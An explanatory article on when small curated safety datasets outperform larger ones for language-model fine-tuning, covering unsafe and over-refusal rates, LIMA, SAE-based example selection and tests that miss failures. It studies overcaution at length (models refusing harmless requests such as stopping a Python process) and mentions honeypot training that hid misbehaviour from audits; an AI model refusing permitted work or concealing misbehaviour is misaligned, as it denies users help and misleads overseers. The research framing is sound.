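# Small curated safety datasets: when they beat larger ones, and how to find their hidden failures before release

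## What safety data does, and what small, narrow and curated mean

Safety data consists of the examples developers use to train a language model to decline, redirect or act well where harm is possible. The term also covers examples used to train a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Published sets for training chat models range from about a thousand examples to several hundred thousand. Some research groups have got better behaviour from small sets than from far larger ones, and small sets take less work to write and check. But they can also leave gaps that their developers' own tests miss. How convincing either observation is depends on what "small" and "better" mean in a given experiment.

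### How developers make a language model, and where safety data enters

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, divides the development of a model into stages, three of which shape its behaviour most. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions gradually improve. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model further to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

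The amount of data shrinks steeply from one training stage to the next, and safety data is a small part of even an ordinary large recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens of more selective text. For the smaller of the two reasoning models, SFT used 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642, about 4%, were safety data. Preference tuning followed, in which the model trains on pairs of responses and comes to favour the better one; about 6% of its 200,000 prompts concerned safety. The RL stage used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

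Safety data usually enters training through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where each example pairs a request with the response the developer wants. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What could I put in its food so that it dies and nobody suspects me?" In the example response, the model declines to help poison the dog and suggests a noise complaint or a mediator. A similar but harmless request might be, "My dog just ate a bar of dark chocolate. How much would it take to kill her?" Here the model explains that the danger depends on the dog's weight and the cocoa content, and tells the owner to call a vet straight away. Both requests are about food that could kill a dog, but only the first asks for help in doing harm.

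During SFT, each example shifts the weights so as to lower the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the example response, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token. The loss falls as the written response becomes more probable. Nothing in the formula records why the response was right. If every example were like the poisoning request, the model could lower its loss by refusing whenever dogs and death came up together, and it would then refuse the chocolate question too. The look-alike example penalises that shortcut.

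Developers can also use safety data elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it in synthetic document training, SFT and RL. In synthetic document training, a base model trains on machine-written articles and stories, for instance about AIs that behave admirably, before any chat training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests safety data between pretraining and SFT. A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and put a safety classifier in front of it. This is part of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls system integration, the assembly of a model and other components into a product.

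### Unsafe rate and over-refusal

The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that the model answers harmfully. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, usually because they resemble harmful ones. If a model gives harmful help on 3 of 40 harmful requests and refuses 9 of 50 harmless look-alikes, its unsafe rate is 7.5% and its over-refusal rate is 18%. A model that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so the unsafe rate is close to useless on its own.

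Some authors fold the two rates into one number. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, define recall $R$ as one minus the average unsafe rate and precision $P$ as one minus the average over-refusal rate, then report

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On the invented test, $R$ is 0.925, $P$ is 0.82 and $F_1$ is about 0.87. (In ordinary classification, precision instead means the share of flagged items that are harmful.) $F_1$ gives the two rates equal weight, so a developer who fears one leaked weapon recipe more than a thousand needless refusals should look at the rates separately.

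Safety and refusal also differ. A reply to the dog-poisoning request that discussed only noise complaints would be harmless but contain no refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) applies two automatic judges to the same fine-tuned models, one rating harm and the other rating compliance, and finds that the choice of judge can change the conclusion about the fine-tuning's effect. The two judges' scores tracked each other more closely for larger models, possibly because small models give less coherent answers, which are harder to judge.

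### Small, narrow and curated

The phrase "narrow curated data" conflates three properties, but a dataset can have any of them without the others. A small dataset has few examples, a narrow one covers few topics or situations, and a curated one contains examples that someone chose or wrote to a stated standard.

Four datasets show how these properties combine. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 general chat examples, only 13 of which dealt with toxic or malicious requests. Li and colleagues designed a set of 2,400 safety examples for variety, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier and the 1,259,451 synthetic records used to develop it. Its developers generated the records from one constitution, a set of natural-language rules about what to block and allow. Kutasov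 and colleagues used 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Dataset | Small? | Narrow? | Curated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes: 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens | No: deliberately varied requests | Yes: filters for quality and style, plus answers the authors wrote themselves |
| Varied safety examples (Li and colleagues) | Yes: 2,400 examples | No: selection for many kinds of risk | Yes: automatic selection, machine-written look-alikes |
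| Classifier records (*HaloGuard 1.0*) | No: 1,259,451 records | No: 29 harmful policies, 2,940 subcategories in all | Yes: written rules and quality checks |
| Ethical advice (Kutasov and colleagues) | Yes: 3 million tokens | Yes in situation, less so in topic | Yes: responses rewritten to fit stated principles |

A dataset built from one constitution can still be broad. The constitution behind *HaloGuard 1.0* has rules on subjects from chemical weapons to copyright. A dataset of about a million records would be narrow if they all covered a single policy. The closest real example is in *Constitutional Classifiers*, where Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to catch only chemical-weapons information. The training data was narrow and curated but not small, and the paper found that adding more of it made the classifiers more robust.

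Whether a dataset is "small" also depends on what it is compared with. A set of three million tokens is four times the size of the one Zhou and colleagues used, but roughly one two-millionth the size of the pretraining text Ettinger and colleagues used.

Some of the benefit that people credit to a dataset's small size probably comes from curation. Fine-tuning a model on school mathematics problems can weaken its safety, so *DataRx* (2026) mixes safety examples into the training data. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset sharply reduced the success rate of attacks. With examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share of safety data rose, which the paper attributes to low-quality or noisy examples. Adding more bad examples probably does more harm, which someone who tested only BeaverTails could mistake for evidence that fewer examples are better.

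### What "outperforms" can mean

A claim that one dataset is better than another may mean fewer harmful answers, fewer needless refusals, better behaviour in new situations, behaviour that lasts through later training, or lower cost. A dataset can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model once on their own 2,400 examples and once on all 19,000 examples in TRIDENT-Edge, the set from which they drew their harmful requests. The larger set gave a lower average unsafe rate (2.0% against 4.4%), but the model trained on it refused 49% of harmless requests on average, against 28% for the small set. The claim that the small set outperforms the large one therefore holds for $F_1$ and over-refusal, but not for harmful answers.

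An out-of-distribution test measures behaviour in new situations that differ in kind from those in the training data. The advice chats of Kutasov and colleagues allow such a test because the user faces the dilemma in training, while in the test the AI faces one itself and has to act. Persistence matters because developers usually continue training after adding the safety data. *Safety Mid-Training* includes a stress test of persistence in which the later SFT mix has 10,000 general prompts and no safety prompts.

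Li and colleagues needed 0.99 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to fine-tune on their set, and put the figure at 289.2 for the recipe behind WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 examples. GPU-hours leave out the labour of making the data. Zhou and colleagues found it laborious to write varied prompts and rich answers by hand. An automatic pipeline shifts that work to large models, which take computing time to generate and check the text. A safety classifier also takes computing time for as long as the product is in use, because it has to process live traffic.

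### Quiet failures

A quiet failure is one that pre-release tests do not reveal. The model misbehaves in a situation that no test covers, so the results show no problem and the model is released.

Datasets of any size can leave failures that go unnoticed, but small ones are more likely to. Their coverage, meaning the range of topics, languages, formats and situations they represent, tends to be narrower, and Li and colleagues concede that their dataset may not cover some extreme scenarios well. The team that picks a few hundred or a few thousand examples also often picks the tests. If nobody on the team thought of requests in Swahili, or requests inside a spreadsheet, when writing the training data, they will probably not think of them when writing the test.

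Zhou and colleagues tried to guard against this and only partly succeeded. They split themselves into two groups, one writing training prompts and the other test prompts. But the groups had been in close contact beforehand, and the researchers acknowledge "certain shared priors" in a footnote. Of the 50 test examples they analysed, 43 had a training example with a related format. They then collected more unfamiliar prompts, for a total of 20, and the model failed on 4 of those, compared with 6 of the original 50. They judged the performance to be similar, which may be right, but a sample of 20 could easily miss a real difference.

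Training and test data can also overlap when different teams make them. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) concerns a detector of harmful prompts that was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak, among other datasets. Both draw on the same corpus of real conversations. The paper isolates 412 test prompts that shared little wording with the training set and used attack strategies absent from it. The detector scored modestly lower on those prompts, so the overlap had raised its scores slightly.

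Generating the training data and the test in similar ways may have a larger effect. Li and colleagues' method of generating look-alikes was inspired by FalseReject, which is also one of their five over-refusal tests. On FalseReject, the Llama model trained on their set refused 11% of harmless prompts, and the one trained on all of WildJailbreak refused 49%. On XSTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand, the order reversed, with the small-set model refusing 35% and the WildJailbreak model 6%. The same reversal appeared with a second base model. The similarity in method may not fully explain these results. Still, a team that had run only FalseReject would have released the small-set model without knowing that it refuses about a third of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

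Training meant to fix a failure can also hide it. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehaviour on their honeypot tests, which are staged situations that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, by training a model on similar scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell on those tests but not on separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it leaves most of the underlying problem in place and makes it harder to detect.

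## Judging whether the model already has the behaviour

Whether a few examples are enough depends mostly on what the model has already learned. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of harm and many instances of people refusing requests. If a model has learned from this text to recognise harm and to refuse, safety data only has to teach it when to do so, and a handful of examples may be enough. Otherwise, the data has to teach both abilities from scratch and probably needs to be much larger. A developer should therefore find out how much of the behaviour the model already has before writing any examples.

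### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues made the general form of this argument in the paper that introduced the 1,000 chat examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, later training teaches the model which style and format to use with users, so a fairly small set of examples should be enough. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls the hypothesis "a dominant perspective" on SFT.

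"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea by fine-tuning a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on the 1,000 examples, without any RL, to produce LIMA. It compared LIMA with the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. Crowd workers who compared the two models' answers to 300 test prompts tended to prefer LIMA's. They also rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

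The Alpaca comparison changes both the quality and the quantity of the data, so it cannot show by itself that 1,000 examples are enough. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing this. It used a 7-billion-parameter model and filtered data from one source, the forum network Stack Exchange. Increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold left the helpfulness grade roughly unchanged.

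The paper has much less evidence on safety. LIMA's training data included 13 toxic or malicious requests, each answered with a partial or full refusal and an explanation. Zhou and colleagues checked LIMA's answers to 30 sensitive test prompts and judged 24 (80%) safe. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA answered six of those safely. It refused outright to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the malice was implicit. In one prompt, a user kept awake by a neighbour's dog asked for something to slip into its food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine and listed the tablet sizes.

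Thirty prompts leave a wide margin of error. If $\hat p$ is the share of safe answers among $n$ prompts, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 24 of 30, the interval is about 63% to 90%, so LIMA's unsafe rate on prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%. For 6 of 10, the interval is 31% to 83%. These ranges account only for chance in which prompts were included in the test.

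A bigger problem is that the safety analysis has no comparison model, so a reader cannot tell whether the 13 examples did anything. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, ran something close to the missing comparison on smaller models. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test and counted the answers that a GPT judge rated as most harmful. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning on the LIMA data raised the share of such answers from 66% to 84%, perhaps because the model had learned to give fuller answers of every kind. The share barely changed for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (80% to 82%), and it fell for a Mistral model (92% to 68%) and a Qwen model (29% to 17%). These mixed results show that including 13 refusals among 987 ordinary answers does not reliably make a model safer.

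But a prompt with a few example exchanges that set the style of answer cut the rate for the untuned Llama 2 7B to 7%. The model could already decline most of these requests, but the LIMA data had not brought that out.

### How often untuned models refuse

Other measurements find that base models refuse a fair number of harmful requests, though the figures vary a lot. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models refuse between 15% and 48% of harmful requests. It traces refusal to a circuit, a connected set of components that holds less than 1% of the model's parameters. Disabling the circuit made models substantially more harmful.

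*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that a base model appeared safe when researchers started its answer with the opening words of a refusal. Pretraining alone can teach a model this pattern, because in ordinary text someone who begins by declining rarely goes on to help.

Some of the refusal behaviour may instead come from chatbots, since recent pretraining text can include conversations in which they refuse requests. In a comment under *Base LLMs refuse too*, its author describes testing Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only a user-and-assistant format, and 100% when an opening line described a helpful and polite assistant, although the author calls a number of the latter "incompetent refusals". A base model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing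 the prompt used.

The pretraining text also matters. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time on the model without reflections, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time on two versions with them. A developer's old results may therefore not carry over to a different base model.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, often comply with harmful requests. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is because they fail to recognise the harm. On 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, reasoning models told the two kinds apart about as well as ordinary chat models did. Adding an instruction to decide whether a request was harmful before responding cut one 7-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmful requests from 80% to 55%.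 That is still a terrible rate, but the drop suggests that much of the problem was the model's failure to act on a distinction it could already draw.

### Ten examples against a thousand

If a model lacks only a habit, very few examples might teach it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model that responded safely to only 38% of harmful requests on average across three tests. They fine-tuned it on three safety datasets. DirectRefusal teaches short, fixed refusals. STAR-1 teaches the model to reason from written policies. R1-ACT, the dataset from In and colleagues, teaches it to assess harm before working on an answer. For each dataset, they trained one model on about 1,000 examples and another on ten.

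| Training data | Safe, JBB-Behaviors | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 28.0% | 38.0% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 50.2% |
| DirectRefusal, 10 | 96.0% | 87.9% | 85.6% | 48.2% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.6% | 50.8% |
| STAR-1, 10 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT, 959 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 18.8% |
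| R1-ACT, 10 | 93.0% | 75.4% | 96.8% | 56.2% |

Training on ten examples achieved most of the improvement on harmful requests that a thousand did, but it also caused heavy over-refusal. The small size of the sets explains only part of this over-refusal, because the model also refused about half of the harmless prompts after training on the full DirectRefusal and STAR-1 sets. R1-ACT is the exception, as the model refused 19% of harmless prompts after training on the full set and 56% after training on ten examples. However, the full R1-ACT set includes harmless requests, while the ten sampled examples were all harmful, so the two sets differ in mix as well as size. Earlier results from In and colleagues show how much the mix matters. When they added 100 harmless examples to their training data, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that a 7-billion-parameter model answered rose from 22% to 70%.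 Its compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 4% to 17%.

The ten examples also restored a habit the model had already learned, which is easier than teaching a new one. The model, s1.1-7B, is an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that was further trained on reasoning problems. The original chat model was safe on 83% of the same harmful requests, but the reasoning training suppressed that habit. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, the tuned models did far better than the original chat model (57%), but a model that refuses half of all suspicious-looking prompts would do well there anyway. These results are not strong evidence about a base model that has never had safety training.

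On a fourth test, BeaverTails, which uses a different automatic judge, the model tuned on 959 R1-ACT examples gave harmful answers 40% of the time, despite safe rates of 97% or more on the other tests. The ten-example version did better, at 29%. Xie and colleagues also report only one ten-example result per dataset, so they don't show how much results vary with the ten examples chosen.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used a single example to return damaged chat models to roughly the level of safety their original developers had reached, or somewhat better. They first fine-tuned the safety-trained models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which raised the unsafe rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained the damaged Llama model for ten passes on one refusal of a request to bypass system security checks, and its unsafe rate fell to zero.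 A Mistral model's rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4%, which is still high but lower than its 23.6% before the damage.

Zhang and colleagues explain this using gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the weights. They compared the gradients of single general refusals with the average gradient over their whole candidate set of 256. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the refusal and the model. If nearly all refusals push the weights the same way, training on a hundred adds little to training on one. If so little training can restore refusal, it may be just as easy to remove.

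The choice of example still mattered. An algorithm had picked the refusal about security checks from the 256 candidates. When the researchers repaired a damaged Llama 2 model with a refusal about malware instead, its unsafe rate was still 16.4%.

### Where more data keeps helping

The best-known challenge to the hypothesis comes from outside safety. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples won easily, with 46.5% against 14.7% on school mathematics and 36% against 21% on questions that need several steps. More data also kept helping. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$,

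$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to the model and task. If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

The models' formatting errors largely levelled off after 100 training examples, while their reasoning errors kept falling with more data. When GPT-4o compared the two models' mathematics answers, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's 84% of the time, although that model was wrong far more often. This raises doubts about the original LIMA result, which is based mainly on which answers people and GPT-4 preferred.

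Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think that much of the dispute comes from loose wording, and restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

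the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. (Here $P$ is a program, not an accuracy.) The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training data or a small change to the weights. The hypothesis then says that for many hard tasks this length is small.

The definition includes a target score, so it can be true both that a little data helps a lot and that more data keeps helping. On school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. These lengths are upper bounds on the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute.

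Neither paper tested safety, but Chen and colleagues did. They trained only the last layer of Llama 2 7B, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next token, to imitate the chat version. This removed every maximally harmful answer on AdvBench, as full chat training had, but recovered only about half of full chat training's gain on mathematics. Refusing a blunt harmful request therefore seems more like formatting than arithmetic, at least for requests like those in AdvBench, which supplied both the training and the test questions.

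Judging whether an ambiguous request is harmful is probably more like the mathematics, because it depends on context and intent. It may well keep improving with more data long after refusals of blunt requests have levelled off. This extrapolates from these experiments, none of which measured it directly.

### Running the check and reading the curve

The easiest check is to prompt the untuned model. A developer can test it on harmful requests and harmless look-alikes under several prompts: a bare chat format, a description of a careful assistant, an instruction to judge harm first, and a few example exchanges. If one of these produces few unsafe answers without many needless refusals, the model already has the behaviour. If none does, that is weaker evidence that the behaviour is missing. The example prompt that worked so well on Llama 2 did not work at all on Chen and colleagues' Qwen model,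 which frequently just ended its answer, yet changing only Qwen's last layer removed its maximally harmful answers.

The next step is to fine-tune copies of the model on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and plot the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate against the number of examples. The share of harmless look-alikes should be the same at each size. Otherwise the curve will confuse the effect of the number of examples with the effect of the mix, as happened with R1-ACT. Training on several different draws of ten is also worthwhile, because Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of a single example made a large difference.

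Each test prompt also needs more than one answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict over 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. A gap of a few points between results with 10 and 1,000 examples may be just noise.

If the unsafe rate is still falling at 1,000 examples, the model is learning something from the data, and more of it will probably help. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the slope alone can suggest that 1,000 examples are enough even when the unsafe rate has levelled off while still high. For example, In and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model once on all of SafeChain, about 40,000 examples, and once on 1,000 examples from it. The model complied with 70.0% of harmful requests after training on the full set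 and 70.6% after training on the sample, compared with 79.1% before training. Training on 1,000 examples of their own, each with an explicit harm assessment, brought compliance down to 17.1%, so the problem was what the model learned from the SafeChain examples.

The over-refusal rate can similarly stay the same as a dataset grows. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) increased a safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples, and at every size, training on reasons alone led to fewer needless refusals than training on refusal statements. When the over-refusal rate is high and doesn't change as examples are added, rewriting the responses is more likely to help than adding more of them.

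If the safety curve is flat at a good level from ten examples onward, the model already has the refusal habit and ten examples are enough to bring it out. Adding more examples of the same kind then improves safety little and can do damage, for instance to the model's reasoning. The curve doesn't show how well the model judges situations outside the test. A model that scores 98% on blunt requests after ten examples has almost no room to improve on that test, so the test can hardly show whether more examples help with subtler requests.

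A curve drawn from openly harmful requests would have missed two mistakes made by the 7-billion-parameter model that In and colleagues trained on R1-ACT. The model classified a request about making and storing chlorine gas at home as harmless because the user said it was purely educational. It also refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program.

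## Choosing the examples and how many to use

If a small set of examples looks sufficient, the developer still has to choose them, often from a pool of tens or hundreds of thousands. Several research groups have published selection methods, usually claiming that the selected examples match or beat the whole pool. These claims are partly right. In some of the experiments, a random sample of the same size does almost as well as the selected one. In others, the small set does better because it includes harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, which the large set lacks.

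### An early test of quantity

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. The requests in the safety examples came from a collection of questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. With more safety examples, the models started to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds.

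Whether safety examples make over-refusal a problem probably depends as much on what they contain as on how many there are. Some people read the finding above as a limit on size, and Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that more than 2,000 safety examples increase over-refusal. But the experiment stopped at 2,000, measured over-refusal on only 50 prompts and used no harmless look-alikes to discourage the model from refusing whenever a prompt contains a dangerous word.

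### How Less is Safer picks its examples

Li and colleagues call their set of 2,400 varied examples Less is Safer. Its 1,200 harmful requests come from TRIDENT-Edge, a dataset of requests generated in the voices of many personas to vary the wording, malicious intent and jailbreak tactics.

Li and colleagues wanted the 1,200 requests that together covered the most kinds of risk, and they counted kinds of risk with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, which people find hard to interpret. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild this list as accurately as it can by combining features. It has many more features than the list has numbers, but only a few may be active at a time, hence "sparse". Many of the features match a recognisable subject. In this SAE, one responds to biological weapons, another to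 legal loopholes and another to question marks. It reads one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and has 131,072 features, of which about 50 are active on any one token.

The selection begins by finding the features that have to do with safety. For each feature $j$, let $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ be the share of TRIDENT-Edge requests in which it is active on at least one token, and let $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ be the same share for Alpaca's general instructions. The feature's score is the difference in log-odds,

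$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}+\epsilon} \;-\; \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}+\epsilon}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm defined when a share is zero. Any feature with a positive score counts as safety-related.

Log-odds give weight to rare features, so a feature for some unusual crime can rank high. Suppose a rare feature is active in 2% of harmful requests and 0.1% of general ones, and a common feature in 60% and 50%. The common feature has the larger plain difference (10 percentage points against 1.9), but its log-odds score is only 0.4, while the rare feature's is 3.0.

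The cut-off at zero is loose. It kept 54,390 of the 77,291 features active anywhere in TRIDENT-Edge, and one of the 50 highest-scoring features is about pedicures. Li and colleagues accept this because they think missing a risk is worse than keeping a redundant feature.

A greedy algorithm then builds the set one request at a time. At each turn it takes the request $x$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|},$$

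where $\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety features in $x$ that no earlier choice has covered, and $|x|$ is the number of words. A 20-word request that adds 60 new features (3 per word) beats a 200-word request that adds 200 (1 per word). After each choice the algorithm recounts, so a near-copy of a chosen request becomes almost worthless.

Without the division by length, the algorithm would favour long requests, many of them jailbreaks. A 17-word request for ways to escape justice for corporate fraud and legal loopholes to exploit ranks high. A 212-word request for help justifying violent protests ranks near the bottom. Most of it is background, and it repeats the plea for help several times.

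To check coverage, Li and colleagues had a language model pick out the safety-related features from written descriptions. The selected requests covered 91.7% of those features, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 requests chosen at random.

The other 1,200 examples are harmless questions that look harmful. They started as mildly suspicious questions from OR-Bench, a collection for testing over-refusal. A generator model rewrote each question to look more dangerous, and a safety classifier checked the result. If the classifier didn't flag the question, the generator tried a more alarming version. If the classifier did flag it, a judge model checked whether it was really harmful. Questions judged harmful went back to the generator, and the rest were added to the dataset.

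One of these questions began as a request for help with a strongly worded message to a public figure. The generator first turned it into a question about tracking an official's private schedule, which the judge rejected as stalking. The judge accepted the next version, which was about monitoring the official's public appearances to voice disapproval there. Another model call wrote the responses, which help with the harmless part of a request and warn about the rest. A professional annotator checked 200 of the finished questions and accepted 91%; the rest were either plainly harmful or too innocent to be useful.

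### What the 2,400 examples achieve

Li and colleagues compared their set with TRIDENT-Edge and with WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 examples, including harmless ones, built from jailbreak strategies found in the logs of real users. The team also trained on 2,400 random examples from each. They used two models without safety training, Llama 3.1 8B (after general instruction training on Alpaca) and Qwen3.5 9B. The rates below are averages over six measures of harmful answers and five tests of over-refusal.

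| Training set | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: F1 | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 87.1 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 64.3 | 5.1% | 35.4% | 76.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 | 2.8% | 40.3% | 73.9 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 71.5 | 10.2% | 33.2% | 76.6 |
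| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 | 10.1% | 28.5% | 79.7 |

Less is Safer has the best F1 on both models, but TRIDENT-Edge has a lower unsafe rate, even at a fraction of its full size. On Llama, a random 2,400 of its examples gave an unsafe rate of 2.3%, against 2.0% for all 19,000. The difference was larger on Qwen, where using the full set cut the rate from 5.1% to 2.8%. For a second TRIDENT set of 26,000 examples, results from a random 2,400 and the full set differed very little.

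On Qwen, as on Llama, the advantage of Less is Safer over TRIDENT-Edge comes entirely from fewer needless refusals. TRIDENT contains no harmless look-alikes, so this comparison mostly shows that a developer should include some. But on the jailbreak part of S-Eval, one of the safety tests, the Qwen model trained on Less is Safer gave harmful answers 26.2% of the time, against 8.8% for the one trained on all of TRIDENT-Edge, a gap that the averages don't show.

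WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison because it includes harmless examples. The Less is Safer set did better, but its advantage depended on the model. On Qwen, it led to fewer needless refusals than WildJailbreak and about the same rate of harmful answers. On Llama, it led to fewer harmful answers and a similar rate of needless refusals.

The benefit of WildJailbreak's size also depends on the model. Going from 2,400 examples to 262,000 cut Llama's unsafe rate from 17.7% to 10.8%, but left Qwen's at about 10%. Over-refusal fell for both models. Perhaps pretraining had already given the newer Qwen model most of what it could learn from WildJailbreak about harmful requests, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

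The three-point lead over WildJailbreak on Llama disappeared when Li and colleagues rebuilt their dataset twice with small changes to the recipe. When they used an SAE with extra training on safety text, F1 on Llama was 79.4, the same as for all of WildJailbreak. When a language model chose the safety features instead of the log-odds score, F1 fell to 74.4, almost entirely because of more needless refusals. On Qwen, the two rebuilt sets scored 88.0 and 85.9, still far above WildJailbreak's 79.7. The recipe is therefore clearly better than WildJailbreak on Qwen, but on Llama it could plausibly score higher or lower.

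### Selected examples against random ones

These results don't show that harmful requests selected by the SAE are better than randomly chosen ones. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 selected harmful requests, with no look-alikes, the selection made almost no difference. The unsafe rate was 2.1%, compared with 2.3% for the random 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge, and over-refusal was slightly worse (56% against 52%).

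The selection method did make a difference in another test. Li and colleagues drew 1,200 examples from the second TRIDENT set in five ways and trained with a learning rate ten times lower, so each update changed the weights less. The unsafe rate, averaged over the same six measures, was 13.1% for random examples, 12.2% for examples chosen by a standard clustering method and 8.9% for the SAE method. They chose these training settings partly to make differences between datasets easy to see. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it exaggerates the benefit to someone who uses normal settings.

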